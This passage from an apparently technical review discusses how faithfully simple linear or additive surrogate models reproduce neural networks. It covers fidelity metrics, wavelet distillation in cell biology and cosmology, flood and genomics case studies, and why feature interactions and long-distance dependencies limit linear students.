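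They also tested whether we can learn anything about patients from a faithful description of a model. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unflawed models. Only 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of features. Much of what a flexible model has learned beyond the familiar risk factors is noise, which a faithful student copies.

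Measuring fidelity separately for each group of people reveals some of the differences that an average hides. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that an additive student of a network trained on census data had an overall fidelity of 98.8 per cent, measured by how well it ranked cases, but its rate of agreement with the network differed between groups by 2.4 percentage points on average. Minority groups generally had the worst fidelity, and the gaps were often larger for students with fewer features, so using fewer features may reduce fidelity more for some groups than for others. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) summarizes such gaps by the largest deviation of any group from the average. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists fidelity per class as an option when one class is rare. In the hospital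 example, fidelity for the affected patients would be zero, but someone would first have to think of examining that combination of disease and drug.

Breaking down the test inputs doesn't help if none of them involve the behaviour in question. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets. The task was to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening partner. They simplified the part of the network that selects which earlier position to use, cutting its representation of each position to as few as four dimensions. On nesting patterns from the training data, the simplified network's predictions matched the original's nearly 100 per cent of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often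 disagreed with it.

Another simplification, which forced the network to use exactly one earlier position, made it slightly more accurate than the original on nesting deeper than it had seen in training. Neither simplified version is a linear student, but a linear student could also agree with its teacher on familiar inputs and still be more or less accurate than the teacher on unfamiliar ones.

### Equal fit with different coefficients

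Suppose that a network values houses at 2,000 per square metre and ignores the number of rooms. Floor areas have a standard deviation of 30 m², and every house has one room per 20 m², rounded to the nearest whole number. Three students might describe this network:

| Student's formula | R² with the network |
|---|---|
| 2,000 × area | 1.00 |
| 1,000 × area + 20,000 × rooms | 0.99 |
| 40,000 × rooms | 0.96 |

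The second student's estimates typically differ from the network's by about 6,000, and only because the room count is rounded. The network's estimates have a standard deviation of 60,000, so the student's R² is 1 − (6,000/60,000)² = 0.99. The third formula is as short as the first and has high fidelity, but it attributes the whole price to a feature the network never uses.

With a perfectly linear teacher and no penalty, least squares would find the first formula. Real teachers are not linear, and a penalty on the weights may favour one of two correlated features for reasons unrelated to the teacher. Small differences between samples can then decide which features remain in the student. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) distilled a teacher 100 times on breast-cancer data and obtained students with different structures. More complex students needed much larger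 samples before their structure became stable. Refitting on fresh samples reveals this instability, but it does not detect a student that is stable and wrong, as the third one would be if the data set did not record floor area.

Very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, a term Leo Breiman coined. The teacher may be just one of these models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) presents this as a reason for optimism, because one of the models may be simple. But it also makes it harder to learn about the world from a student's weights. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* describes several equally accurate models whose explanations differed even in the order of importance of features such as inquiries and delinquencies. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) presents such differences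 as established for models of gene activity. A perfect student of one network would therefore still describe only that network, and retraining the network might change the student's weights without changing either model's accuracy.

With query access to the network, an analyst can separate the effect of floor area from that of the number of rooms by entering a house of 200 m² with two rooms. But the training data included no such house, so the network's estimate may show how it extrapolates and little about how it estimates the value of ordinary homes.

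### Prediction, attribution and mechanism

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) study whether a language model with public weights can stand in for one that outsiders can only query. They define prediction fidelity as the squared correlation, r², between the two models' log-odds for an answer. To measure attribution fidelity, they delete one sentence or word from the input, record how much each model's log-odds change, and correlate the changes. Mechanistic fidelity compares what happens inside the two networks after the same deletion, which requires access to the internal values of both.

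A linear student can match the network's predictions but be wrong about which inputs produce them. In the house example, adding a room without adding floor area raises the second student's estimate by 20,000 but doesn't change the network's.

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models. The last three rows cover only models with public weights.

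| What they compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.45 |
| Effect of deleting a word | 0.17 |
| Average attention to each part of the text | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.84 |
| Alignment of that change with the answer | 0.20 |

Attention, the weighting a transformer gives to earlier parts of its input, was very similar across models. But it barely predicted which deletions would change the answer (median r² = 0.002), so two models could attend to the same sentences while relying on different ones.

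The gap between prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity is partly statistical. Log-odds for "yes" and "no" questions form two separate clusters, so any two models that usually answer correctly will correlate across the clusters. Among questions whose true answer was "yes", prediction fidelity fell to 0.50 and attribution fidelity was 0.43. Among "no" questions, the figures were 0.41 and 0.43. On "yes" questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was higher, at 0.56 against 0.21 for prediction fidelity. The same effect can inflate an R² calculated on a linear student's log-odds, which is easy to check by calculating R² within each class.

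Averages over all questions also don't show where a surrogate is useful. Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, identified the sentence that mattered most to the closed model GPT-4o in 82 per cent of cases where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and in 47 per cent of other cases. Chance would give 29 per cent. These comparisons are between large language models that were not trained to imitate each other, so the numbers do not carry over to linear students, though at least the first two tests do.

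Mechanistic fidelity makes little sense for a student that is a single weighted sum, because it has no intermediate steps to compare with the teacher's. It matters for more elaborate surrogates that model a network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms, so a surrogate may contain features that the original lacks. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in a surrogate, the original may still have one.

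### Must an approximate explanation be wrong?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against calling surrogates explanations. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate is sometimes wrong. For example, one that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time gives an incorrect explanation for one case in ten. Rudin doubts that anyone can trust an explanation without knowing whether it is one of the incorrect ones.

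Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after adjustment for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not use race at all, except through features that correlate with it. If the true effect of age is a curve and the surrogate fits a straight line, the resulting error can end up in the weight of any feature that correlates with age. Changing only the race on a set of records and checking whether the scores changed would show whether COMPAS uses race directly, but outsiders cannot do this because the system is proprietary.

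She would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions", and wherever possible she would use a readable model that makes the decisions itself. She argues that complex models are often not significantly more accurate on structured data with meaningful features.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) answers that science has always used simplified models that are false in known ways. Oh argues that an approximate explanation can produce real understanding if its user knows where it departs from the original and tests its consequences, and adds that a readable model is also an approximation, of the world rather than of another model. That comparison works less well for a defendant than for a researcher looking for hypotheses. A readable model that sets the defendant's score is what decided his case, however poorly it describes the world, whereas a surrogate only approximates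 the model that decided it. Oh admits that the argument does not yet supply measurable criteria for how close an approximation has to be.

According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), simplified models can reliably predict a system's behaviour over a restricted domain, but can mislead lay users who take them as explanations of how the system works. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) likewise requires that the user know where the simplified model is reliable and where it isn't. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which few linear students short enough to read would meet. The surrogate must reproduce every available observation of the original, though it need not describe the original's reasoning.

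Measuring the student's error answers part of Rudin's objection. Anyone who runs the teacher on a new case can also run the student and see whether the outputs agree, so the one case in ten where they disagree can be found. Agreement for the wrong reason is harder to detect and requires attribution tests. An engineer can still use a student with known error on a stated population to see which features the teacher's outputs generally follow, or to identify a possible fault to look for in the teacher.

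Whether the teacher is worth keeping depends on how much accuracy it adds. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured this by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box reached 0.917, and an additive model fitted directly to the labels reached 0.900. Predictors built from explanations of the black box came close to its AUC, though according to the paper an unfaithful explanation could also score well. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. Here, that report would have shown that the black box's AUC was 0.017 higher than the additive model's.

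## In which domains has it worked, and what do they have in common?

The heart-disease and stroke data in earlier sections are tables whose columns already have medical names, so a student can use the columns as features. Signals, images and DNA are harder, because a single reading, pixel or letter means little on its own. Even there, small students built on a few simple features have sometimes matched or beaten their teachers, though in each case most of the work went into the features.

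An early example of a readable student for a deep network used tabular clinical data. In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che and colleagues (2015) trained boosted trees to imitate networks that predicted outcomes for intensive-care patients, a method they called mimic learning. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Like the single tree in the heart-disease test, it can represent interactions between features, so mimic learning is only weak evidence about linear students.

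### A wavelet shaped by the teacher

Ha, Singh and Yu (2021), in *Distilling neural networks into wavelet models using interpretations*, describe adaptive wavelet distillation, which is closer to a linear student. It uses a trained network to design features for a signal or an image, then predicts from a few of them.

A wavelet transform rewrites a signal as a list of coefficients, each measuring how strongly a short pattern appears at one place and scale. The simplest pattern compares neighbouring values. For example, the signal 2, 2, 2, 8 has two pairs, with averages of 2 and 5 and internal differences of 0 and 6. The 6 marks a sharp rise near the end. Repeating the step on the two averages gives an overall average of 3.5 and a difference of 3, which describes the slower rise from the first half to the second. The numbers 3.5, 3, 0 and 6 are enough to rebuild the original signal exactly.

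Longer patterns respond to smoother shapes, such as a gradual rise followed by a fall. Engineers usually design these patterns by hand. One standard pattern, the Daubechies 5 wavelet, comes from a filter of ten numbers. A wavelet transform needs two such filters, one that takes local averages (h) and one that takes local differences (g). Adaptive wavelet distillation learns only h, then derives g by reversing the order of h's numbers and alternating their signs.

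It does so by minimising a loss with three parts:

(1/m) Σ ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/m) Σ W(h, g, x) + γ Σ ‖a(x)‖₁

Here x is one of the m training signals, and x̂ is the same signal rebuilt from its coefficients. The first part, the reconstruction loss, penalises any information that the transform loses.

The second part, W, keeps the filters a valid wavelet. Among other things, it requires the numbers in h to sum to √2 and their squares to sum to 1. It also requires the numbers in g to sum to zero, so that a flat stretch of signal produces a difference of zero. The neighbour comparison above meets these conditions if h is (1/√2, 1/√2) and g is (1/√2, −1/√2). W also includes λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours wavelets that describe each signal with few large coefficients.

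The third part of the loss uses the teacher network. The method rebuilds the signal from its coefficients and passes it to the network, so the network's output becomes a function of the coefficients. The attributions a(x) are the rates at which the output changes with each coefficient. The loss penalises the sum of their absolute values, weighted by γ.

A small example shows why the penalty carries information from the teacher. Suppose a network multiplies each of two neighbouring readings by 3 and adds the results. The attributions to the raw readings are 3 and 3, which total 6. The coefficients that h and g produce are the scaled sum and difference of the readings. The network responds only to the sum, so the total attribution falls to 6/√2, or about 4.24, and the penalty is smaller. In general, the penalty pushes the wavelet towards shapes that match whatever the network responds to.

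Here the teacher network influences only the features, and an ordinary regression fits the weights to the measured outcomes, never to the teacher's outputs. This is how a teacher can raise the best performance a linear student can reach, and it also means the student does not have to copy the teacher's errors.

The underlying paper, *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021), first tested the method on artificial signals whose outcome depended on a few Daubechies 5 coefficients. The experimenters trained a network on these signals and started the wavelet from three other shapes, one of them a noisy version of the true wavelet. The distilled wavelet moved much closer to the true one each time, and in two of the three cases it was almost indistinguishable from it. However, they chose the λ and γ values that brought the distilled wavelet closest to the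 true one, which isn't possible with real data.

### Forty readings and ten simulated universes

The first real test came from cell biology. Cells take in large molecules by folding a patch of their outer membrane into a pit coated with a protein called clathrin. Some pits fail, but when one succeeds, another protein, auxilin, arrives to help take the coat apart. Biologists can make both proteins glow and film them. The task was to predict auxilin's average brightness from a series of 40 clathrin brightness readings, with 2,936 series for training and 1,005 for testing.

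The teacher was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a series one step at a time and keeps a running summary called its hidden state. The student was a linear model. The experimenters computed wavelet coefficients at five scales and kept the six largest at each scale, and the student predicted the auxilin signal from these 30 coefficients.

The second test was to estimate the total density of matter in the universe from maps of its mass, which astronomers infer from the way gravity bends the light of distant galaxies. All the maps were simulated, using ten sets of cosmological parameters, and 100,000 of them were used for training. The teacher, a deep image network called a ResNet, reached an R² of 0.92 on 10,000 test maps. The student used small filters taken from the distilled wavelet to find peaks in each map, then estimated the density from the number of peaks of each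 height.

| Model | Cell biology: R² (higher is better) | Cosmology: error, in units of 0.01 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wavelet (Daubechies 5) | 0.197 | 1.569 |
| Adapted wavelet without the teacher | 0.231 | 1.354 |
| Teacher network | 0.237 | 1.156 |
| Adapted wavelet with the teacher | 0.262 | 1.029 |

The students trained with a teacher network scored best in both tests. In cell biology, about half of the improvement over the standard wavelet came from adapting the wavelet to the signals, which does not require a network. The teacher mattered more in cosmology, where the wavelet adapted without it did worse than the Roberts cross (error 1.259), a simple hand-designed filter from earlier work.

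The student's improvement on the LSTM in cell biology is less impressive because the LSTM was a weak teacher, with an R² of 0.237 that left more than three quarters of the variation in auxilin unexplained. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* describes the gain as a 10 per cent increase in R², which is equivalent to a reduction of less than 2 per cent in the typical prediction error. The student's score varied by only about 0.001 between runs with different random seeds, but this doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on a single set of 1,005 series. With fewer than 3,000 noisy training examples, a large network may also have fitted some of the noise, which a regression with 30 weights has less freedom to do.

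The cosmology teacher was much stronger, and the student's error was still 11 per cent lower than the teacher's. The gap is about three times the combined standard deviation of the two estimates, which makes it harder to argue that adaptive wavelet distillation beats only poor networks. The student's last step compares a map's peak counts with the average counts for each simulated universe and chooses the nearest, so it is not a linear regression. Because the student is small and easy to inspect, the result is good evidence for simple students built on well-chosen features, but it is weaker evidence for linear ones.

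Experts could recognise the features that both students detected. The cell-biology wavelet responds to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, which matches the slow assembly of a pit and its rapid breakdown. The cosmology filters are symmetric and resemble filters that astronomers had already designed to detect peaks. Researchers can use such agreement to check that a model has not learned an artefact of the simulation or the microscope. But the wavelet may not be unique. In the cell-biology test, different values of λ and γ produced very different wavelets, although within a reasonable range they all responded to sharp changes in the signal. Cross-validation chose among them by predictive accuracy, so a biologist interpreting the chosen wavelet should also look at the next most accurate ones.

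The student is also much faster, taking 0.0002 seconds per prediction against 0.0449 for the LSTM. Ha and colleagues count only 10 parameters in it, apparently those of the wavelet filter, since the regression has 30 weights of its own. Training, however, requires second derivatives of the teacher to penalise attributions, and these take a lot of computation for a large network. The result can also be unstable unless the search starts from a known wavelet.

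### The step before the linear model

In the cell biology problem, a success can begin early or late in the 40 readings, and its timing should not affect the prediction. If timing carries no information, a linear model on the raw readings can do no better than give every reading the same weight, so it measures only the total. A series with a single reading of 5 and zeros elsewhere then gets the same prediction as one with five separate readings of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the model cannot distinguish a sharp peak from scattered small bumps.

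Taking the largest value solves the problem, since it is 5 for one series and 1 for the other, wherever the peaks are. This step is non-linear because the maximum of two signals added together is generally not the sum of their maxima, so no fixed set of weights on the readings can reproduce it. Counting the peaks in a map is non-linear for the same reason. In both tests, these non-linear steps had removed the problem of location before the final, simple step began.

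People who knew the subject chose these steps. Biologists expected the size of a clathrin event to matter more than its timing, and cosmologists had used peak counts before. The teacher influenced the pattern that the student detects, but not the decision to keep the largest matches.

When location is removed this way, leaving a student only the six largest coefficients at a scale, the order of the corresponding events and the distance between them are lost unless a single wavelet is long enough to cover both events. That loss did little harm with 40 readings of one pit, but it would be serious in a sentence, since only word order distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

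### Floods in 5,203 river basins

Flooding depends on earlier weather as well as the latest storm, because snow that fell months ago may melt and ground that is already wet absorbs less rain. Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026), in *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, built student models for a network that has to account for these delayed effects.

The teacher is an LSTM that predicts a river's flow on a given day. Its inputs are the previous 365 days of 14 variables, including rainfall, temperature and soil moisture, and 51 fixed attributes of the river basin, such as its slope and vegetation. Its median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency across basins was about 0.60. This score compares predicted with measured flow and is calculated in the same way as R².

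Levinkopf and colleagues gave the student a summary of how the weather data had affected the teacher's predictions, rather than the year of data itself. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from the individual inputs, to find which variables on which days had raised or lowered each of the teacher's predictions. This produced more than 5,000 numbers per prediction. They grouped the days into seven windows, from the latest three days to the oldest six months. For each variable and window, they recorded the net contribution, the total size of the contributions, their average timing, and how concentrated they were on a few days.

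A clustering algorithm then sorted the predictions into six groups with similar contributions. The study provisionally names each group after its main drivers. In "delayed snowmelt", for instance, the teacher relies mostly on snow and temperature over long periods, and in "convective flash flood" it relies on steep slopes and rain in the last two days. Finally, a small network learned to use the 256 numbers in the teacher's hidden state to estimate the probability that a prediction belongs to each group. The student receives these six probabilities.

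The study compared three ways of turning the probabilities into a predicted flow:

| Student | Median score across basins | Share of basins scoring above 0.7 | Score with all basins pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive linear: one set of weights for all basins | 0.25 | 18.8% | 0.67 |
| Deep network with the probabilities and basin attributes | 0.60 | 39.9% | 0.83 |
| Context-aware: linear, with weights that depend on the basin | 0.70 | 50.3% | 0.88 |

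These scores measure how closely a student matches its teacher on the 10 per cent of days with the highest flow in each basin, not how well it predicts actual river flow.

The naive linear student fails for the same reason as the single garden weight in the house example. Melting snow may swell a river far more in a steep, rocky basin than in a flat one with absorbent soil. The context-aware student handles this by adjusting a common set of weights for each basin. For a given basin, its prediction is still a constant plus six weighted probabilities.

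The naive student does much worse than its score of 0.67 over all basins together suggests, because large flows have the most influence on that score. The median across basins shows how it does on a typical river.

The context-aware student also beat the deep network, which had the same information. Levinkopf and colleagues suggest that the deep network overfitted its training years, 2001 to 2014, and that the student's simpler structure generalized better to the test years, 2018 to 2020. The comparison covers only one deep network design, and a better one might narrow the gap. Still, it is a reasonable example of a restriction that helped because it matched how rivers work.

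The features mattered as much as the basin-specific weights. When Levinkopf and colleagues replaced their windows and statistics with simple sums over three periods and rebuilt the context-aware student, its median score fell from 0.70 to 0.24. A simple sum cannot distinguish a week of steady rain from a cloudburst with the same total.

Some of the low scores come from the measure. Basins with scores below zero mostly had very steady flow, and the student's typical error there was 0.14, compared with 0.51 in the basins with high fidelity. Dividing by a small variance makes a small error look large, as it did for the poorest homes in California.

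Only part of this student is easier to read than its teacher. Each basin has six weights and a constant, for a total of 36,421 numbers across the collection. A neural network produces these numbers from the 51 basin attributes, so a reader can see the snowmelt weight for one river but cannot tell why it is higher than another river's. The names of the six groups are also provisional, although a hydrologist checked them against examples from each group.

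More importantly, the student cannot run without the teacher. The six probabilities come from the LSTM's hidden state, so the LSTM has to process the full year of weather before the student can forecast a flood. By then, the LSTM has already connected last winter's snow with this week's warm spell. The study is good evidence that a short, nearly linear formula can summarise what the network has computed, but it doesn't show that such a formula could compute the same thing directly from the weather records.

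### Short stretches of DNA

Genomics suits an additive student because DNA is a sequence written in four letters, so the student can have one weight for each letter at each position. Biologists train deep networks to predict, for instance, how active a gene will be given the DNA around it. They want to know which letters matter, especially which short patterns, called motifs, attract the proteins that switch genes on and off.

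Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, introduced SQUID, a method that fits simple surrogate models to genomic neural networks. It approximates the network only in a region of sequences that the user chooses, for example the variants of one known sequence. In their tests on several networks, SQUID identified motifs that were more consistent across locations in the genome than those found by established methods.

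SQUID also corrects for non-linearity in the measurements used to train such networks. Suppose each of two motifs adds 3 to an underlying score, but the measured activity cannot rise above 5. Together, the motifs then appear to add 5 instead of 6, as if each weakened the other. An additive score passed through a single curve that levels off can describe this without any interaction between the motifs. Some apparent interactions in a network's output arise this way, and a suitable link function removes them.

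Restricting the surrogate to variants of one sequence is another way to solve the problem of location, besides taking the largest coefficient. If a motif always starts at position 50, the weights from that position onwards have a stable meaning, whereas they would mix its effect with that of whatever else occurs there if it could start anywhere.

The length of DNA an additive student can cover depends on what the DNA contains, so SQUID's results do not establish one safe length. DeepSTARR takes 249 letters as input, BPNet about 1,000, and Enformer about 200,000. SQUID's code, *squid nn*, includes both additive students and students with a term for every pair of positions. For 249 letters, an additive student has 996 weights, and the pairs add almost half a million. Enformer's input has about 20 billion pairs of positions, each with 16 combinations of letters.

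Interactions between elements are hard to avoid over long distances. Genes respond to control elements that may lie tens of thousands of DNA letters away. *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024) presents CREME, a set of tools that alters parts of a sequence and records how the network's prediction changes. Applying CREME to Enformer revealed elements that raise or lower gene activity, and complex interactions between them. Suppose that removing one element lowers the predicted activity by 10, removing another also lowers it by 10, and removing both lowers it by only 12. An additive student with one weight per element would predict a fall of 20 for removing both if it were right about each single removal.

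CREME analyses Enformer directly rather than fitting a student, so it doesn't measure how much fidelity an additive student would lose. Its results make a large loss likely wherever an input contains several interacting elements. Even within shorter sequences, the arrangement of motifs can matter. *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2025) describes gene control as depending on the motifs, their arrangement and the surrounding sequence. An additive student is therefore safest for small changes to one short sequence, where the arrangement hardly varies.

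### Conditions that the cases share

In all the successes, the final model received a short input of fixed size. The clearest case is cell biology, with 40 readings reduced to 30 coefficients. The flood teacher reads thousands of values, but its student receives six, and the cosmology student receives a list of peak counts instead of a whole map. Only the simple model's input has to be short, so the original input can be long if something else summarises it without discarding what the answer depends on. The teacher did this in the flood study, while in the other two, people used their knowledge of the subject to choose a rule for summarising the input.

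The features also had names, or at least shapes that a specialist could recognise. The best example is the build-up and collapse of clathrin, which biologists can compare with what they know about clathrin-coated pits. The flood groups are a weaker example because their names are provisional. Having recognisable features matters more for interpreting the student model than for its accuracy.

For a linear student to work, its features must leave few interactions unaccounted for. The flood study provides the most direct evidence. Its students had a median fidelity of 0.70 with an interaction between event type and basin, and 0.25 without it. The clinical models from the stroke trial also support this, since no single weight could reveal their subgroup faults. In genomics, SQUID can limit interactions by restricting how far the sequence varies.

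The condition these studies tested least is a stable range of inputs. The cell-biology study split one collection of series at random, so the test cases resembled the training cases. The cosmology maps all came from one family of simulations. Only the flood study tested on later years, though in the same basins. Support for this condition comes mainly from cases where it did not hold, such as the linear surrogate of California house prices, which was much less faithful among the poorest homes.

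No study varied all four conditions separately, and none gradually lengthened the inputs to see when the student broke down. The list is a pattern in a handful of cases, though it agrees with the limits that the developers report. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* warns that text and DNA lack the multi-scale structure that makes wavelets useful, and would not benefit from the method.

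The published cases are probably a favourable sample. The developers of each method ran the tests and chose problems for which they had reason to expect good features. A team whose linear student performs far worse than its network also has little reason to publish. In genomics, *Position* (2026) argues that research must move beyond anecdotal evaluation of interpretability methods. The flood study comes closest to reporting results for every case in a large collection, which is more informative than a few successful examples. In about half of its 5,203 basins, even the best student had a fidelity below 0.7.

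## Why do long-distance dependencies defeat a linear student?

A linear student can use a word at any distance. Suppose every letter to an insurance company begins with "Claim" or "Enquiry", and this word determines which of two departments should answer. A student with one weight for the first word sorts every letter correctly, even if the letter is ten pages long. It adds up all its features at once, so a word on the first page can count as much as one on the last.

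A linear student also handles a word that can appear anywhere easily enough, as long as the word always means the same thing. If "flood" makes a claim more urgent wherever it appears, the student needs only one feature, which is 1 if the letter contains the word and 0 otherwise.

The trouble starts when one word changes what another contributes, as in "my neighbour's house flooded but mine did not". It also arises when the relevant word can stand anywhere and only the rest of the text shows which word is relevant. Both are interactions, and there is a simple test for them. Take two yes-or-no features, A and B, and let f(A, B) be the teacher's output. If f is linear, then

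f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

In other words, changing A has the same effect whatever B is. The house prices from earlier fail this test, because a garden adds 25,000 in a town and 5,000 in a village. A network that rates film reviews also fails, because deleting "not" from "not good" should raise the rating, while deleting it from "not bad" should lower it. If the student has a link function, the test applies to the total before the link, such as the log-odds.

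The distance between A and B matters because it makes interactions much harder to turn into features. Distance does not appear in the equation, so two words can pass or fail the test whether they are adjacent or a thousand pages apart.

### How much of the teacher a linear student can keep

The loss from interactions can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Write each yes-or-no feature as +1 for yes and −1 for no. The four average house prices, in thousands, then fit one formula:

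price = 227.5 + 25 × town + 7.5 × garden + 5 × town × garden

For example, a village house without a garden comes to 227.5 − 25 − 7.5 + 5 = 200, where the +5 is the interaction.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) explains that every function of yes-or-no features can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus weighted products of features. Mathematicians call this formula the Fourier expansion. A first-order term contains one feature, a second-order term contains the product of two, and so on.

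If the features are independent and each is +1 half the time, no two terms are correlated. Multiplying two different terms cancels any feature they share, because its square is always 1. At least one feature remains, so the product averages to zero. The variance of the function is therefore the sum of its squared coefficients, excluding the constant. For the house prices, it is 25² + 7.5² + 5² = 706.25.

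The best linear student keeps the constant and the first-order terms. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) proves that the student's mean squared error is exactly the sum of the squared coefficients it leaves out. Here that is 5² = 25, the same distance between student and teacher as in the earlier worked example. The student's R² is the first-order share of the variance, 681.25 / 706.25, or 0.96. Most of the variation in these prices comes from the separate effects of town and garden, so ignoring the interaction adds little error.

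The loss is much larger when the output depends only on a combination. Suppose a teacher outputs 1 if all of k conditions hold and 0 otherwise. For a feature x that is +1 when its condition holds, (1 + x)/2 equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The teacher's output is the product of k such factors. With two conditions, this gives

(1 + x₁)/2 × (1 + x₂)/2 = ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂

With k conditions, multiplying out gives 2ᵏ terms, one for every possible selection of features, and each has the coefficient 1/2ᵏ. One of them is the constant, and k of the others are first-order. Since all the coefficients are equal, the best linear R² is just the number of first-order terms divided by the number of non-constant terms:

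R² = k / (2ᵏ − 1)

The table gives the result for several values of k and for two other rules.

| Teacher's rule | How often the answer is yes | Best linear R² |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 conditions hold | 25% | 0.67 |
| All 3 conditions hold | 12.5% | 0.43 |
| All 5 conditions hold | 3.1% | 0.16 |
| All 10 conditions hold | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| At least 2 of 3 conditions hold | 50% | 0.75 |
| An odd number of conditions hold (2 or more conditions) | 50% | 0 |

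The last rule is called parity. Its only non-constant term is the product of all the features, so it has no linear terms, and the best linear student gives every feature a weight of zero. Changing any one feature always changes the answer, but a reader might conclude from the zero weights that none of the features matter.

These figures measure how closely the student matches the teacher's numerical output. A student that only has to choose between yes and no can sometimes do better by applying a cut-off to its total. O'Donnell includes "all conditions hold" among the rules that a weighted sum with a cut-off can compute exactly, since the student can count the conditions that hold and check whether the count reaches k. A cut-off helps less with parity, where with two features it can get at most three of the four combinations right. It doesn't help when a combination is one contribution among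 many, as when having a garden in a town adds to the price of a house.

Rare combinations can make the student look better than it is. Ten independent, evenly balanced conditions all hold in one case in 1,024, so a student that always answers no is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Bun remarks that such a rule is practically a constant. The R² of 0.01 shows that the student has learned almost nothing about when the combination occurs.

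Most words also appear in far fewer than half of texts. If two independent conditions each hold with probability p, the same calculation shows that the best linear model predicts whether both hold with an R² of 2p / (1 + p). This gives the table's 0.67 at p = 0.5 and rises to 0.95 at p = 0.9, where one condition is usually enough to predict the answer. But if each of two words appears in only 1 per cent of texts, the R² is 0.02. A rule about two uncommon words is therefore far harder for a linear student than the table suggests, unless the pair has its own feature.

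### Why n-grams don't reach far enough

When the two words are adjacent, an n-gram such as "not good" gives the pair its own weight. Much of the success of linear models on short texts depends on this.

An n-gram has to include every word between its two ends. To connect the first and last words of "not, despite what the reviews say, good", the student needs a seven-word n-gram. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁸ of these, compared with 10¹² three-word n-grams. The larger problem is that changing "reviews" to "critics" produces a different n-gram with a separate weight, so what the student learned from the first phrase does not carry over to the second. Singh and colleagues note that ordinary n-gram models generally give all unseen n-grams the same weight, such as zero.

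An analyst could instead use a feature for each pair of words at each pair of positions, ignoring the words between them. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of positions, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million ordered pairs, so there would be about 5 × 10¹³ features, fifty times the number of possible three-word runs. Each text contains only 499,500 of these features. A million texts with no features in common would therefore cover 1 per cent of them, and real texts would cover much less because they repeat common words so often.

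A teacher can label as many texts as the analyst wants, but this does not reduce the number of features. Storing one four-byte weight per feature would take about 200 terabytes. If the answer depends on three words, the number of features rises to about 1.7 × 10²⁰.

Ignoring exact positions reduces the list to 100 million pairs, with features such as "'not' appears somewhere before 'good'". This may work well in a short sentence, but in a text of 1,000 words, "not" will often appear before "good" without having anything to do with it. The feature is then 1 in many texts where the interaction is absent, so its weight is an average over texts with and without the interaction. The analyst has to choose between features that are too specific to learn and features that are too vague to be useful.

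Singh and colleagues found a possible example in brain recordings from a person listening to stories. They predicted the activity of small brain regions from 20 words of the story. Two regions seemed to respond strongly only when "says" appeared together with "me" or "you". They note that additive models have difficulty with such a pattern, even with n-grams, because the words may not be close together. A decision tree can check for one word and then for the other, and their tree-based method predicted both regions better than their additive one. They chose these two regions from more than 95,000 to illustrate the pattern, so the result does not show how common it is.

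In this case, a person who knew about the pattern could add one feature for it, and the additive model could then represent it. The number of possible pairs is a problem only when nobody knows which ones matter.

### Which noun does the verb agree with?

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so we write "the keys are" but "the key is". In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

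If every sentence had this pattern, a linear student could easily handle agreement by putting all its weight on the first noun and ignoring the second, regardless of the distance to the verb. But sentences vary, and a single short word can determine which noun the verb agrees with. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses pairs of openings such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". The next verb agrees with "toys" after the first opening, as in "The toys of the boy are broken", and with "boy" after the second, as in "The toys that the boy likes".

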